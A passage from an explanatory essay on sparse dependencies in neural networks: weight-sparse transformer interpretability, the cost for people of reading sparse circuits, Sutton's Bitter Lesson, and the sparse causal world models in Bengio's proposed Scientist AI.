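Making the models wider while keeping the number of non-zero weights the same improved the predictions and shrank the circuits. Each unit then has fewer connections, and there are more possible places to put them. Training on more text also improved the predictions, but it generally made the circuits larger. The team had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights.

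A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), examined single weights instead of whole circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in such models can be explained individually, which is not true of dense models. This suggests that the simplicity extends beyond the 20 tasks, but it doesn't reduce the computation needed to obtain it.

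### Few connections are not few dependencies

Sparse weights limit a network's calculations but not the dependencies in its beliefs. The simplified bracket circuit has only four connections, but one of its attention heads averages over the whole text, so its answer can depend on every opening bracket among up to 256 tokens. A network can also combine many concepts over several layers. If each unit takes input from only four others, it can depend on $4^5 = 1{,}024$ units five layers below.

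Conversely, a network whose weights aren't sparse can learn the probabilities of a sparse graph. The Delta-AI sampler for the artificial graphs does this with three ordinary layers of 512 units each and no restriction on the number of connections between layers. So the extra computation that Gao and colleagues report comes from making the weights sparse, and a system with a sparse factor graph doesn't necessarily need it.

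### Can a person understand a large sparse model?

People have trouble relating more than about four variables at once, so they can follow a rule about three concepts more easily than a rule about thirty. But a sparse model can have far too many rules for anyone to read. Gao and colleagues needed about one working day to explain each circuit, and they had picked tasks whose circuits looked simple. At nine connections per working day, ten million connections would take one person over 4,000 years. Software could do some of this work, and many connections may follow the same pattern, but sparsity alone doesn't make the task manageable.

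Circuits also share parts with the rest of the network. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections in total, and the circuit uses nine of them. The six channels of the bracket circuit have 283 connections, and related components that the simplified explanation leaves out have another 1,217. Someone who started with one of these channels without knowing the task would have to work out which connections mattered.

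Long chains of rules are also hard to interpret, even when each step is easy. Suppose a person interprets each step correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others. She will interpret an entire 100-step chain correctly only 37% of the time.

If a subject has dense dependencies, a sparse model has to leave some of them out or represent them somewhere else. In the earlier example, 100 independent predictors together explained 25% of an outcome's variance. A model that keeps only five of them is easy to read, but it explains 1.25% of the variance, a twentieth of what all 100 explain.

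The alternative is to combine all 100 predictors into a new variable, such as a "risk score" that adds them up. The predictions are then as good as before, but anyone who asks why the score is high still has to look at 100 contributions.

A new variable that summarises others helps people understand a model if they can use it without going back to what it summarises. The temperature of a room meets this condition for most purposes. It summarises the motion of an enormous number of molecules, but someone deciding whether to open a window doesn't need to know about any of them. A patient who wants to know what to change, however, may need to look at the factors behind a risk score.

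The sparse language models contain a dense part. Gao and colleagues added a full table, with about 4.2 million entries, of how likely each of the 2,048 tokens is to follow each of the others, so that the sparse parts would not have to memorise these frequencies. Dense parts are easier to understand when they have a regular form, and this table is easy to understand because every entry has the same simple meaning.

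### Does built-in structure lose to scale?

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that over seventy years of AI research, the most successful methods have been general ones that can make use of more computation. Researchers tend to build in what they know about a subject because this helps with the computers they have. As computers become much more powerful, methods that rely on search and learning overtake the hand-built ones. His examples include chess, Go and speech recognition.

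If Sutton is right, sparse dependencies might be one more human idea that helps small systems and holds back large ones. Language models have become very capable without a built-in factor graph, and Claude models came to work with few concepts at a time without being designed to. Goyal and Bengio argued that more data and computation would be "important but insufficient without additional inductive biases". That claim is harder to defend now than when they first wrote it, at least for abilities that a system can learn from large amounts of text.

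The form of sparsity matters because computers process some forms faster than others. According to Gao and colleagues, one widely used graphics processor can perform about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on everything else. A network whose few weights are scattered irregularly can't make good use of the faster dense multiplication, so they conclude that such networks can never be as efficient as dense ones. This fits Sutton's argument, since a method that can't exploit the available computation will fall behind. But the limitation doesn't apply to methods like Delta-AI, which use dense networks.

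Goyal and Bengio accept part of the objection. They describe built-in assumptions as "training data in disguise", meaning that enough real data can replace them. With large datasets, they say, flaws in the assumptions show most, and even good assumptions may help less. They therefore suggest testing an assumption where a learner has only a few examples of a new situation. A rare disease, for instance, has few patients however much computation is available, so a doctor's assistant might still benefit from knowing that most symptoms have few direct causes.

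This is a reasonable reply, but a large model can also apply what it learned from other data to the rare disease. The fair comparison is between a system with built-in sparsity and a large pretrained model given the same few cases, because a small network trained from scratch is too weak a baseline.

Another reply is that every successful method contains assumptions. Goyal and Bengio list attention and depth among them, and both have worked very well at large scale. On this view, Sutton's argument counts against building in facts about particular subjects, such as chess openings, and much less against a general assumption about how concepts are related. Goyal and Bengio add that the assumption doesn't have to hold everywhere. A learner could have one part that uses sparse dependencies where they exist and another that models everything else. This would limit the harm in domains where dependencies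 are dense, but the learner would need a reliable way to decide which part to use.

### What Bengio kept in Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose "Scientist AI", a system that would explain observations and estimate probabilities without pursuing goals. They present it as a safer alternative to AI agents and as a way to check agents' proposed actions. Its two main parts are a world model that generates theories and an "inference machine", a neural network that uses those theories to answer questions.

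The system is still supposed to produce explanations "in the form of sparse causal models that introduce abstractions". Each sample from the world model describes part of a causal model, giving some statements about the world, their values, and the direct causal links between them. This is close to Bengio's earlier idea that a thought covers a small part of a larger graph.

However, sparsity is now justified by a preference for short theories, which enough evidence can override. Before it sees the data, the system gives each theory a probability that halves with every additional bit needed to write the theory down. Naming one of 30 concepts takes about five bits, so adding a cause to a rule makes a theory about 30 times less probable in advance. The addition is worthwhile only if it makes the data at least 30 times more probable.

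Preferring short theories is slightly different from preferring small factors. A system that prefers short theories can accept the rule about a majority of thirty votes as it stands, but the 2019 hypothesis would require extra variables to break the rule into smaller factors.

Bengio and colleagues also expect limited computing power to favour theories that need little computation. In principle, quantum physics covers all of chemistry, but nobody can use its equations directly to predict the behaviour of large molecules. A system with limited computing power would underestimate how well those equations fit the data, so it would prefer the approximate rules of chemistry or, at larger scales, those of biology. By the same reasoning, it might reject a correct theory with dense dependencies because it can't calculate what the theory predicts. The resulting sparse theories would be useful, but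 they would owe part of their success to the system's limited computing power.

They think the theories should be understandable, but they don't expect the whole system to be. The inference machine's direct answers will often be as hard to explain as a physicist's quick guess about how water will flow. They want users to be able to ask for increasingly detailed justifications. In this design, the explanations are sparse, but the network that does most of the calculation remains dense.

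The plan also contains an answer to Sutton. The rules of Go fit on one page, but playing well takes a large network and an enormous number of practice games, which a computer can generate from the rules. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues want to learn a compact world model from real data and use it to generate as many training examples for the inference machine as the available computers allow, so more computation would always help.

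But the rules of Go were known in advance. They acknowledge that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules, and that researchers have so far applied methods for inferring theories only to short theories about particular subjects.
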